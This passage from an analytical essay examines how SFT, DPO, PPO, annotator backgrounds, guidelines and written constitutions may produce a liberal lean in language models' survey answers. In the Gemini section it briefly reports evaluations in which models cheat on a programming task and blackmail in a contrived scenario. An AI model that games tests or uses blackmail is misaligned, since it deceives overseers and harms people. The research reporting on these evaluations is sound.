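DPO shifted stances strongly in both directions. In the Llama 3 3B model previously trained on WildChat, support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the preferred responses supported it, and opposition rose by 0.46 when they opposed it. On abortion, the shifts were 0.84 towards support and 0.90 towards opposition. The researchers say that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance it rarely took after SFT, but the abortion result doesn't fit this well.

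PPO hardly changed the same model. Its support for immigration changed by 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other, while its opposition rose by 0.08 when the preferred responses in the data opposed immigration. The researchers attribute the small shifts to the KL penalty, and they found larger shifts when they weakened it.

But PPO had a large effect on the model that had trained on Alpaca. When the preferred responses in the data expressed opposition, PPO raised that model's opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54. DPO raised them by 0.26 and 0.31. The paper also lists the same result for a Qwen model, but its drift magnitudes are identical to Llama's in every cell, probably because of a copying error. The two results should therefore count as evidence from one model.

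The difference probably arises because PPO learns only from responses that the model itself produces. After training on WildChat, the model mostly stayed neutral or refused, so the reward model seldom had an opposing response to reward. After training on Alpaca, the model took sides more often, so there were more such responses to reward. DPO doesn't need the model to produce them, because it trains on responses already in the dataset. DPO's learning rate was also 20 times higher than that of PPO and SimPO, so some of its larger effect could be due to larger steps rather than the algorithm.

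So preference optimisation can overturn a stance that SFT taught, provided the comparisons contain a clear political contrast. The two public datasets mostly lack one. Showing that annotators' choices or reward models were the main cause of the liberal shift would therefore require evidence that the comparisons used for the commercial models contained such a contrast, or that the reward models had acquired a political lean from another source.

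### The politics of each stage's data

If models copy the stance of their SFT data, the political content of those data matters. Few developers publish them. OLMo 3 is an exception, since its developer released the data for pre-training, SFT and DPO, and *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares all three. The researchers sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each source and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

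| OLMo 3 data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (main part) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Pre-training (final part) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The SFT data have the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents because they contain almost no right-leaning text. Compared with the main part of pre-training, their share of left-leaning documents is 41% lower and their share of right-leaning documents is 83% lower.

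The classification is reasonable but not exact. On a test set of news articles, the two models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. The researchers also checked, without a classifier, which news sites the political documents came from. In the main pre-training data, 84.6% of the documents from sites with a known lean came from left-leaning outlets. This adds little evidence, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were classed as left-leaning.

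The documents' topics also change between stages. The political documents in the SFT data often deal with stereotypes, discrimination and respectful answers to harmful requests, which are not among the most common topics in the main pre-training data. Some of the "left-leaning" examples may therefore be replies in which an assistant declines to repeat a stereotype. A model that imitates these replies could learn both a safety rule and a political lean.

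The ratio for the DPO data can't be interpreted in the same way as the ratio for SFT. During SFT, a model learns to imitate every example, so an excess of left-leaning examples affects it directly. DPO instead trains the model on the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair. If both lean left equally, the pair adds to the ratio of 4.46 but doesn't push the model left. The ratio counts documents by their lean and doesn't measure whether the preferred responses lean further left than the rejected ones.

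### What changes after the base model

The same researchers tested OLMo 3 at each stage with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for example that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. For each statement, they sampled 30 answers to each of 72 combinations of wording and instructions, for a total of 2,160 answers. They then computed the model's stance on eight policy issues on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always supports the policy.

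The base model already took the same sides as the later versions. It leaned towards a larger welfare state, environmental protection, civil rights and international cooperation, and against free-market policies, budget cuts and limits on migration. All versions were close to the middle on law and order. The base model's stances were weaker than those of the later versions, and on two of the eight issues they did not differ significantly from zero.

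Training seems to strengthen a model's existing lean more than it changes the lean's direction. This fits Aldahoul and colleagues' results for Llama better than those for Qwen. Stances probably become stronger partly because the model answers more consistently. Base models often fail to follow the instructions in a survey prompt, and a model that answers erratically gets a stance near zero whatever its lean.

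The researchers also compared each model version's stances with those in its training data. They measured the data's stance on an issue as (S − O)/(S + O), where S documents support the policy and O oppose it. Across the eight issues, the correlation was 0.92 between the base model and the main pre-training data, 0.96 between the SFT version and the SFT data, and 0.93 between the DPO version and the DPO data. The average over seven pairs of model and dataset was 0.88. Two of the pairs involve other base models, Falcon 2 (0.88) and Pythia (0.66, not statistically significant).

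A correlation over eight issues can show little more than that the model and the data have a similar pattern of support and opposition. If post-training tripled the strength of the model's stance on every issue, the correlation with a given dataset would stay the same, so it can't detect the amplification seen in the checkpoints. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99 for the base model and from 0.80 to 0.99 for the SFT version, so the rise from 0.92 to 0.96 could easily be chance.

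The choice of issues also helps produce a high correlation. The left tends to favour four of the policies and the right tends to favour the other four, so any left-leaning model will score high on one half and low on the other. Suppose the data's stances are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 on the left's policies and −0.3, −0.3, −0.6 and −0.6 on the right's, while a model's are 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, then −0.6, −0.6, −0.3 and −0.3. The correlation is 0.80, even though within each half the model's stances are strongest where the data's are weakest.

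The correlation also doesn't show which data a model learned from. The pre-training datasets of the three model families correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo's stances would probably also match text it was never trained on. The researchers describe the link as an association, not proof of a cause. Proof would require changing the data and retraining the model, as Bhatia and colleagues did for SFT and others have done with controlled mixtures of different groups' opinions.

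The evidence that a lean was present before post-training is therefore the base model's own answers, not the correlation. This evidence comes from one model family with 7 billion parameters, and it is hard to reconcile with the near-even answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got from base models. The methods may explain the difference. They read a single letter from the model, whereas the OLMo study averaged thousands of sampled answers and could detect a much fainter lean.

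### Evidence from Gemini

Both of these studies used small models and public data. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a short informal post, describes an experiment on commercial models. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, gave them SFT on Gemini's usual mixture of examples, and compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

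The tests covered decisions in ethical dilemmas about AI behaviour, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran the SFT-only models and the released models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The two versions behaved very similarly throughout. This surprised the team, who warned that it might not hold for other model families or for later versions of Gemini.

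The post reports no results on opinion questions, so it supports a role for SFT in the survey shift only by analogy. The refusal test is its closest link to that shift, since refusing is a form of non-commitment. Still, the post makes the findings of Bhatia and colleagues harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of small models and public datasets.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, from the same Google DeepMind team, reports that removing the SFT examples that display a trait often fails to remove the trait from the model. Removing them should work if SFT examples put the trait there. The team analysed expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. The SFT-only Gemini had all three traits, although other models did not.

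Political leanings may work the same way. A developer could delete every openly left-leaning document from the SFT data and still get a left-leaning assistant, for instance if pre-training had supplied the lean and SFT only brought it out. It is therefore safer to conclude that answers change during SFT than that left-leaning SFT documents cause the change. The number of such documents in OLMo 3's data makes them a plausible cause, but not a proven one.

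### How OpenAI trained the davinci models

It is hard to tell which stage of training caused the liberal lean that older work found after human feedback. Perez and colleagues (2022), cited by Santurkar and colleagues, tested models on contentious statements written by other language models and found that models trained on human feedback often took left-leaning and pro-environmental positions. This is evidence that preference optimisation caused the lean only if the same models leaned less to the left just before that stage.

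OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison of this kind, because the company did not train them all the same way. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* includes three tuned models of davinci size. According to OpenAI, only text-davinci-003 went through PPO, while text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained with FeedME, a form of SFT whose examples include responses written by people and the model's own responses that reviewers had rated 7 out of 7. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's description of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. It corrects an earlier post that had blamed reinforcement learning for the narrow range of text-davinci-002's outputs.

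FeedME brings annotators' preferences into SFT. If π₀(y) is the probability that the model writes response y, and q(y) is the chance that a reviewer gives it full marks, the responses that pass the selection follow the distribution

π_selected(y) ∝ π₀(y) × q(y)

This has the same form as the optimum of preference optimisation, with q(y) in place of exp(r(y)/β), but the effect is usually milder. If the model is evenly divided between answers A and B, and reviewers give full marks to 60% of the A responses and 40% of the B responses, then 60% of the selected examples are A. With a reward model and β at 0.1, the optimum would be 98% A. So for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, timing rules out PPO as a cause, but the reviewers' opinions could still be one.

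The scores that Santurkar and colleagues published for each model show how the differences between groups grew. The third column of the table below subtracts the score for very conservative people from the score for liberals, and the fourth subtracts the score for the poorest group from the score for the richest:

| Model | Training | Liberal minus very conservative | Richest minus poorest | Average over five ideological groups |
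|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | base | +0.002 | −0.024 | 0.776 |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | +0.018 | −0.006 | 0.709 |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | +0.033 | +0.006 | 0.755 |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | +0.060 | +0.016 | 0.696 |

The difference between how well the models matched liberals and very conservative people grew by 0.058 in total, and 0.031 of that growth was already present in text-davinci-002, which had no PPO training. So was three quarters of the change for income. Text-davinci-001, also trained without PPO, matched all the ideological groups much less well than davinci did, so PPO isn't necessary for the general fall in scores either. Model size may also matter, since the difference grew by only 0.007 between the much smaller ada and its tuned version, text-ada-001, and both stayed closer to very conservative people than to liberals.

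PPO may have added the remaining 0.027. But the average score also fell from 0.755 to 0.696 between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so some or all of the 0.027 could come from sharpening a lean that text-davinci-002 already had.

The comparison is also weaker because the base model changed between text-davinci-001 (GPT-3 series) and text-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5 series), from davinci to code-davinci-002, which had trained on a mixture of text and code. OpenAI also noted that it generally used the best datasets available, so two models with the same training method could have learned from different data. The step from davinci to text-davinci-001 comes closest to holding the base model fixed, and it accounts for 0.016 of the 0.058. The further 0.015 at text-davinci-002 could come from better SFT data or from the new base model. Santurkar and colleagues did not test code-davinci-002, whose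 score would have helped to separate these two explanations.

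## The annotators' own backgrounds and opinions

The simplest explanation of the liberal shift is that the people who wrote and ranked the responses held liberal opinions and passed them on. It would account for the resemblance that Santurkar and colleagues saw between OpenAI's annotators and the groups closest to its tuned models. To explain the survey results, the idea needs four premises:

1. Annotators come disproportionately from groups whose opinions differ from the general public's.
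2. They judge responses partly by their own opinions.
3. The example responses and comparisons therefore favour those opinions.
4. Training passes this imbalance on to the model, even on questions that no annotator ever saw.

Experiments show clearly that training can pass on an imbalance of opinion to a model, but there is much less evidence that annotators' politics created such an imbalance.

### Who the annotators were

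For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI's paper on the project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), includes a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. The table compares their answers with the American groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best:

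| Trait | Annotators who answered | Groups that the tuned models matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 53% undergraduate degree, 37% master's degree | Well educated |
| Age | 74% under 35, none 65 or older | Not over 65 |
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | (all respondents lived in the US) |
| Politics | Not asked | Liberal |
| Income | Not asked | High |
| Religion | Not asked | None, or a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism |

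Only the data on education clearly support the resemblance. The match on age is weak evidence, because the base models also matched people over 65 poorly, even though no annotator had influenced those models. The survey has no data on politics or income, where the change in ranking was clearest.

We also can't infer much about these annotators' politics from their degrees. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers, of which four came from Filipinos, four from Bangladeshis and three from Americans. Educated Americans may well be more liberal than other Americans, but most of these annotators came from other countries, where the same pattern would have to hold. If anything, the annotators' likely religions seem not to match the models' opinions. Most Bangladeshis are Muslim and most Filipinos are Catholic, whereas the tuned models were closest to people of no religion or of certain faiths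 other than Islam. A better test would compare the models with survey respondents in the Philippines and Bangladesh, but OpinionQA can't be used for this because all its respondents live in the United States.

It isn't certain that these people trained the models in the survey, either. Santurkar and colleagues warn in a footnote that OpenAI has not disclosed which datasets or crowdworkers it used for its production systems, so they can't conclude from their results that the models reproduce the annotators' opinions. Annotator pools also differ between projects. The 21 annotators who answered a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, were more likely to be White and American. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that by January 2024, ordinary users in 193 countries could also give OpenAI feedback.

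The InstructGPT survey is therefore decent evidence that one group of annotators was young and educated. It is not evidence that they were liberal.

### Selection for agreement with the researchers

How annotators were selected may also matter more than their backgrounds. OpenAI says that it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it used a screening test. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and responses for sensitive content, including political content, and measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels. They also measured agreement on rankings of responses, graded the candidates' own replies to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement and an average grade of 6 out of 7.

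Annotators chosen this way could share the researchers' sense of what is offensive or one-sided, whatever their age or nationality. The model's opinions would then come from the researchers, and a survey of annotators' backgrounds would not reveal that. OpenAI partly acknowledges this, writing that it aligned the model to its researchers' preferences as well as the annotators'.

Screening the annotators seems to have made little difference to how strongly they preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3, the base model. OpenAI hired a second set of contractors from the same two companies without testing them, and their preference was about as strong. But this comparison couldn't reveal a difference in politics, because InstructGPT was much better at following instructions, which almost anybody would have noticed.

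### When an annotator's opinion can affect a comparison

OpenAI also concedes that contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may affect their value judgements. It did not measure how much. A small extension of the standard formula for annotators' choices shows what the effect would depend on:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + w·s·d))

Here q is how much higher response A's quality is than B's, and d is how much more liberal A is than B. The annotator's stance is s, which is +1 for a liberal and −1 for a conservative, and w is the weight the annotator gives it. If both responses take the same side, d is zero and the annotator's politics don't affect the choice, however strong they are. This is roughly the case in common public datasets, where the paired responses differ little in the values they express.

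Suppose instead that A and B are equally good but argue opposite sides, and that w·d is 1. A liberal annotator then picks A 73% of the time and a conservative 27%. If 70% of the annotators are liberal, A wins 59% of the comparisons. Preference optimisation with β at 0.1 can again sharpen that to about 98%. A moderately lopsided pool could therefore have a large effect if its annotators often see responses that disagree politically.

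Annotators may not often see political prompts. Among the training prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, annotators marked 7.7% as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgement. Many of the requests in the 7.7% could have had no political content.

On the few political prompts, though, one annotator's views could have a large influence. An annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Most comparisons had only one annotator, so there was usually no colleague with different politics to offset that person's choices.

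OpenAI tested whether preferences differ between annotators by dividing them into five groups, training reward models on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices correctly, against 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. The small difference suggests that the reward models mostly learned preferences shared across the whole pool.

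This is weak evidence about politics, however. If nearly all the annotators shared an opinion, the reward model would learn it and predict the fifth group's preferences just as well. If they instead disagreed completely on the 7.7% of prompts that asked for opinions, accuracy on those prompts would fall to 50%, but overall accuracy would fall by less than two points.

### Whether background predicts preferences

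To test directly whether annotators judge by their own politics, researchers would need to show people of different backgrounds the same prompt and responses. Ratings from ordinary conversations are hard to use for this because people choose what to talk about. Participants in PRISM, for example, wrote their own prompts. If conservatives gave lower scores than liberals, they might have disliked the politics of the replies or asked about subjects that the models handle badly.

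Santurkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disagreed about how to label toxic language and ethical questions. That makes it plausible that annotators' judgements depend on who they are. But disagreement alone doesn't show that annotators divide along political lines, or that their differences would affect a choice between two helpful replies.

Annotators' backgrounds can also affect their comparisons independently of their political opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If these interpretations vary between countries or age groups, the comparisons will too, and a researcher could easily mistake that variation for a difference in values.

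### Annotations without a stable preference

The main and more radical argument of Ghafouri and colleagues is that many annotations may not express a preference at all. They draw on decades of opinion-poll research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, which suggests that they had no settled view. An annotator who has to choose between two responses may likewise choose without preferring either.

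The researchers looked for such cases in PRISM by finding pairs of near-identical prompts and replies that the same person had scored. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then examined 44 of these cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference, and 14 (32%) as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important. Four looked like mistakes in the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

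One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores conflicted, not a share of all annotations. In about 80% of the original pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other. The classification also depends partly on the content. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting offers no basis for a preference, while an unstable score for a controversial answer usually counts as a constructed preference. The cases with no signal were therefore mostly ones where an annotator's politics could not have mattered.

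Random answers would also weaken a political lean without removing it. Suppose half the annotations in the example above are coin flips. Response A then wins 55% of the comparisons instead of 59%, and the optimally tuned model picks it 86% of the time instead of 98%. The lean would disappear or reverse only if the unstable answers favoured the other side.

A second dataset suggests that political groups don't differ much in how consistent their answers are. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, and their demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency. This result covers only how steady people's ratings are, so it doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives rate the same prompt differently.

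The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters annotators for consistency could therefore end up with a stricter standard of harm without selecting for any political opinion.

So annotators' opinions could plausibly affect their comparisons, and the instability of some ratings doesn't rule this out. But none of these results measures how much politics influences annotators, and InstructGPT's data contained few opinion prompts, which limits how large the effect could have been.

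### What training does with a mixture of opinions

There is much better evidence on what happens once the data are imbalanced. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on controlled mixtures of two groups' opinions. They used OpinionQA to compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' majority answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200, 156 and 104 questions respectively.

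They trained on half of the questions (the "covered" ones) and held back the other half to see whether the opinions spread. To get enough data, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to help rewrite each covered question in 25 ways. They then made 11 versions of each dataset, with the share of answers from the first group rising from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both methods in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has the model produce several answers to each question, here eight, and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. The researchers drew one group at random, in proportion to the mixture, and rewarded answers that matched that group's majority answer. The last stage of each path used the unbalanced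 mixture, and any earlier stages used equal shares.

The outcome measure is an agreement score:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the same count for the second group. If p is the first group's share of the mixture, the researchers define amplification as agreement − p when p is above one half, and as p − agreement when p is below it. If a model trained on 70% Democratic answers has an agreement score of 0.9, it has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

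Averaging the published results over the three models and the three pairs of groups gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On this scale, 0 means the model's agreement follows the mixture exactly, and +25 is the highest possible average. A model that agreed equally with both groups, whatever the mixture, would score −25. On the covered questions, 44 of the 45 separate results were positive. The exception was Qwen on education, when DPO came last.

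The negative figures for uncovered questions correspond to agreement moving 59% to 80% as far as the mixture did, so the opinions still spread to questions the model had never trained on. The spread was much stronger for party (87%, averaged over all five paths) and religion (82%) than for education (39%). A model that learns Democrats' answers to some questions seems able to work out their answers to others, while the opinions that separate graduates from less educated people may form a less recognisable pattern.

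This is the best support for the claim that training can extend annotators' opinions to questions they never considered. But the uncovered questions were quite similar to the covered ones, since they came from the same polls and divided the same two groups. Agreement also changed mainly when the mixture was between 30% and 70%, and levelled off beyond that.

### How far training exaggerates the mixture

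Liu and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion, but some of the measured amplification comes from their score, which counts only the most probable answer. If a model learns a 70–30 mixture faithfully and gives the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question, its most probable answer is always the Democratic one, so its agreement score is 1.

If the researchers randomly spread the two groups' answers over the 25 versions of each question, a model that just reproduced the mixture would show an average amplification of about 21 points. SFT's average was 15, so exaggeration isn't needed to explain the covered results for SFT.

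The researchers repeated the analysis with the models' full probability distributions, and amplification was smaller but still present. It fell most for SFT, and they note that the ranking of the training paths may depend on which score they use. Even the second score can reach its maximum without exaggeration. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an answer, a model that gives it a probability of 70% exceeds both groups' shares and counts as fully aligned with the Democrats.

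There is better reason to expect real sharpening with DPO. The experiment set β at 0.1, so for a model that starts evenly divided, the optimum after a 70–30 mixture favours the majority's answer by about 4,800 to 1. The measured probabilities also became more concentrated. After training on a balanced mixture, confidence (1 minus normalised entropy) was below 0.25 with SFT alone, about 0.7 with SFT then DPO, and above 0.9 with SFT, DPO and then GRPO.

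GRPO amplified less when it came last, probably because it trains the model on differences between its own answers. If all eight answers give the same option, they get nearly the same reward, and the model learns little from them. Running DPO first makes this more likely because it concentrates the probabilities on fewer options, which would explain why DPO followed by GRPO gave the weakest amplification.

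Amplification also disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The models still learned the more common opinions, but agreement rose roughly in line with the mixture. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the results for direct answers may overstate the effect in those models.

### How an earlier lean survives later training

The same study shows that the order in which a model is trained on different opinions matters. The researchers first used SFT to give 11 copies of Llama different political leanings, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and then tried to bring them back to the middle. A second round of SFT brought every copy back with a mixture between 40% and 60%. After DPO on a balanced mixture, the copies stayed close to where they had started. Those with extreme leanings needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to return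 to the middle.

This follows from the formula for the optimum, in which evenly divided preferences leave the starting model's probabilities unchanged. GRPO had a similar problem. When it followed both SFT and DPO, four of the 11 copies never reached equal agreement with any mixture.

If SFT has already given an assistant a liberal lean, a politically balanced group of annotators in the comparison stage would probably not remove it. Researchers who want to trace the lean to annotators would therefore have to look at the people who wrote the SFT examples as well as those who compared responses.

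### From survey answers to ordinary comparisons

The main limitation of Liu and colleagues' experiment is that it trains directly on survey answers. Every DPO pair matches one group's majority answer with the other's, so the two answers clearly disagree politically and differ in nothing else. Ordinary annotators have written guidelines and compare long replies that differ in accuracy, length and tone, on subjects such as recipes, code or job applications. In the formula above, every comparison in the experiment has a large d and a q of zero.

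Adding general-knowledge questions to the data did not remove the amplification, which suggests that opinions can survive some dilution. But the added questions were unrelated to the opinions, whereas an annotator who likes one reply's politics and the other's clarity has to choose between them.

The experiment also can't show how lopsided real annotators' opinions are, because the researchers chose the mix of opinions themselves. It does show that an imbalance would be enough to shift a model's survey answers, including its answers to new questions. It is still unknown whether OpenAI's data contained such an imbalance.

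### Comparisons labelled by AI models

Another objection is that annotators' backgrounds matter less than they used to, because developers now have AI models do some of the judging. Ghafouri and colleagues describe models as increasingly replacing human evaluators. When a model chooses between responses, human annotators' demographics can't directly explain the result.

One reply is that the judging model may have learned its preferences from people. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this in an experiment on distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". They took pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for an opinion. They then trained students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families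 on those answers and measured

preference gap = agreement(student of teacher 1) − agreement(student of teacher 2)

where teacher 1 leaned towards the first group and teacher 2 towards the second. The gap was positive for every training path, dataset, pair of groups and student model, on covered and uncovered questions alike. It also appeared with the mathematics questions, which the teachers answered in free text, so the students weren't just copying a habit of picking certain option numbers.

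This makes it risky to assume that data from a model are politically neutral just because the task is. But the experiment is only an approximate test of AI labelling, because the students imitated the teachers' answers. A closer test would have two teachers with opposite leanings choose between responses to ordinary requests, then train a student on each set of choices.

An AI judge could also have a stronger effect than a human workforce with the same average lean. In the earlier example, the conservative 30% of annotators partly offset the liberal 70%, so response A won 59% of the comparisons. If a single model with the liberal annotators' preferences made every choice, A would win 73%.

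But the reply supports only part of the original argument. A judging model's lean could come from earlier annotators, its developer's rules or its pre-training text, and the fact that it passes this lean on to another model doesn't show which.

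## Instructions to annotators and the developer's written rules

Annotators and AI judges both apply standards that a developer has set. Some developers write guidelines for annotators to follow when they write or compare responses. Developers can also have an AI model judge responses by written rules, build training data and tests around those rules, or put them in a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

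When annotators follow a developer's rules, the effect of the rules is easy to mistake for the annotators' own opinions, because the comparisons record only which response each annotator chose.

### Guidelines for annotators

OpenAI asked its InstructGPT annotators for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response did what the user intended, a truthful one didn't invent facts or promote conspiracy theories, and a harmless one treated people with respect and didn't denigrate groups. These aims can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

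These guidelines don't mention a party or an ideology, yet they can favour one side on particular subjects. Suppose an annotator compares two answers about immigration, and the one that argues for stricter limits also calls immigrants criminals. The guidelines count against that answer whatever the annotator thinks about immigration.

The formula for annotators' politics needs one more term to include this:

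P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + w·s·d + g·h))

The terms for quality and the annotator's politics are the same as before. The new quantities are h, how much better A follows the guidelines, and g, the weight the annotator gives the guidelines. The new term doesn't contain the annotator's stance, s, so it pushes liberal and conservative annotators in the same direction.

Suppose A and B are equally good, w·d is 1, and half the annotators are liberal. Without guidelines, A wins 50% of the comparisons. With guidelines, if g·h is also 1, liberals pick A 88% of the time and conservatives 50%, so A wins 69%. Without guidelines, the pool would have to be 91% liberal for A to win that often. A researcher who saw only the comparisons couldn't tell these two cases apart. Distinguishing them would take an experiment in which the same people judged the same responses under two sets of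 guidelines.

The effect on the assistant also depends on what the reward model learns. If its data include polite arguments for stricter limits, it can learn to penalise the insult but not the position. If the insult and the position nearly always occur together, it may penalise both, and a rule about respect then gives the assistant a political lean.

Not every developer gave annotators detailed guidelines. When Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF comparisons, it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful, according to its explanation quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). Annotators' opinions could therefore affect the data more than they would under detailed guidelines, although Anthropic still told annotators to look for harm.

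### Rules that train the model directly

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some human judgements with a written list of principles called a constitution. A typical principle has the form "Choose the response that is most respectful". The method starts from a model that already follows instructions and has two phases:

1. The model answers a prompt that invites a harmful response. It then criticises its own answer in the light of one principle and rewrites it. The developer uses the rewritten answers for SFT.
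2. The model writes pairs of responses, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, which then steers preference optimisation.

The training procedure picks one principle at a time, but it uses each principle many times. Anthropic also trains on human comparisons of helpfulness, so a lean in a constitutional model's opinions could still come from annotators.

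A few principles with a political side effect can matter even in a long list. Suppose the AI judge always prefers the more liberal of two responses under 6 out of 50 principles and is indifferent under the other 44. The liberal response then wins 56% of the comparisons. If the reference model gave the two responses equally often and β is 0.1, the optimally tuned model gives the liberal response 92% of the time.

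*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is more transparent than human feedback, because the public can read and debate its principles but can't see the reasons behind crowdworkers' choices. A constitution also makes causes easier to study, because a developer can change the text and keep the rest of the training the same.

Developers have since moved to longer documents. OpenAI trains its models towards its Model Spec and tests them against it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but not every detail of how it produces that behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much of the Spec's influence passes through annotators and how much through AI judges. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for human readers, whereas Anthropic addresses *Claude's Constitution* to its model, Claude, and says the document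 plays a crucial role in training.

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and its effect ends when the developer removes it. It can't explain the shift in OpinionQA, because Santurkar and colleagues gave the models little more than a question and its options. But researchers can use system prompts to test what written rules can do without retraining the model.

### What the rules ask on contested questions

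In its 2026 account, OpenAI describes objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override. It also promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules of the 2025 version. Anthropic asks Claude to offer "balanced perspectives where relevant" and to be "wary of actively promoting its own views".

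A model that followed such rules in a survey should pick a neutral option or decline to answer, rather than lean liberal. But the rules do not cover questions where every option takes a side and the model has to choose one. A lean it acquired elsewhere can then determine its answer, even if its developer wanted neutrality.

Anthropic's written rules complicate this prediction, because they also count "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers" as dishonest when they serve to avoid controversy. Claude may still decline to give an opinion. A model that followed both rules would openly decline a question instead of hedging, so a survey would record more refusals but not necessarily more answers of "neither".

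Other rules could produce a lean as a side effect. In Mowshowitz's list, the rule on objectivity appears with "Uphold fairness" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". Anthropic's list of values that Claude should weigh includes the protection of vulnerable groups, equal treatment and animal welfare, but also the rule of law, political freedom and the benefits of innovation. When a poll question asks whether a minority faces discrimination, a model trained on rules against prejudice may give the more sympathetic answer. A rule on accuracy could have a similar effect on answers about climate change, where American liberals are more likely than conservatives to give the answer that most climate scientists support.

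If such rules caused the liberal shift, it should be larger on discrimination, immigration and climate than on taxes or the size of government. If annotators instead passed on their general politics, the model would be more likely to lean liberal on all these subjects. OLMo 3's SFT data contains many documents about stereotypes, which fits the explanation by rules, but OLMo's base model already leaned liberal.

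### When principles conflict

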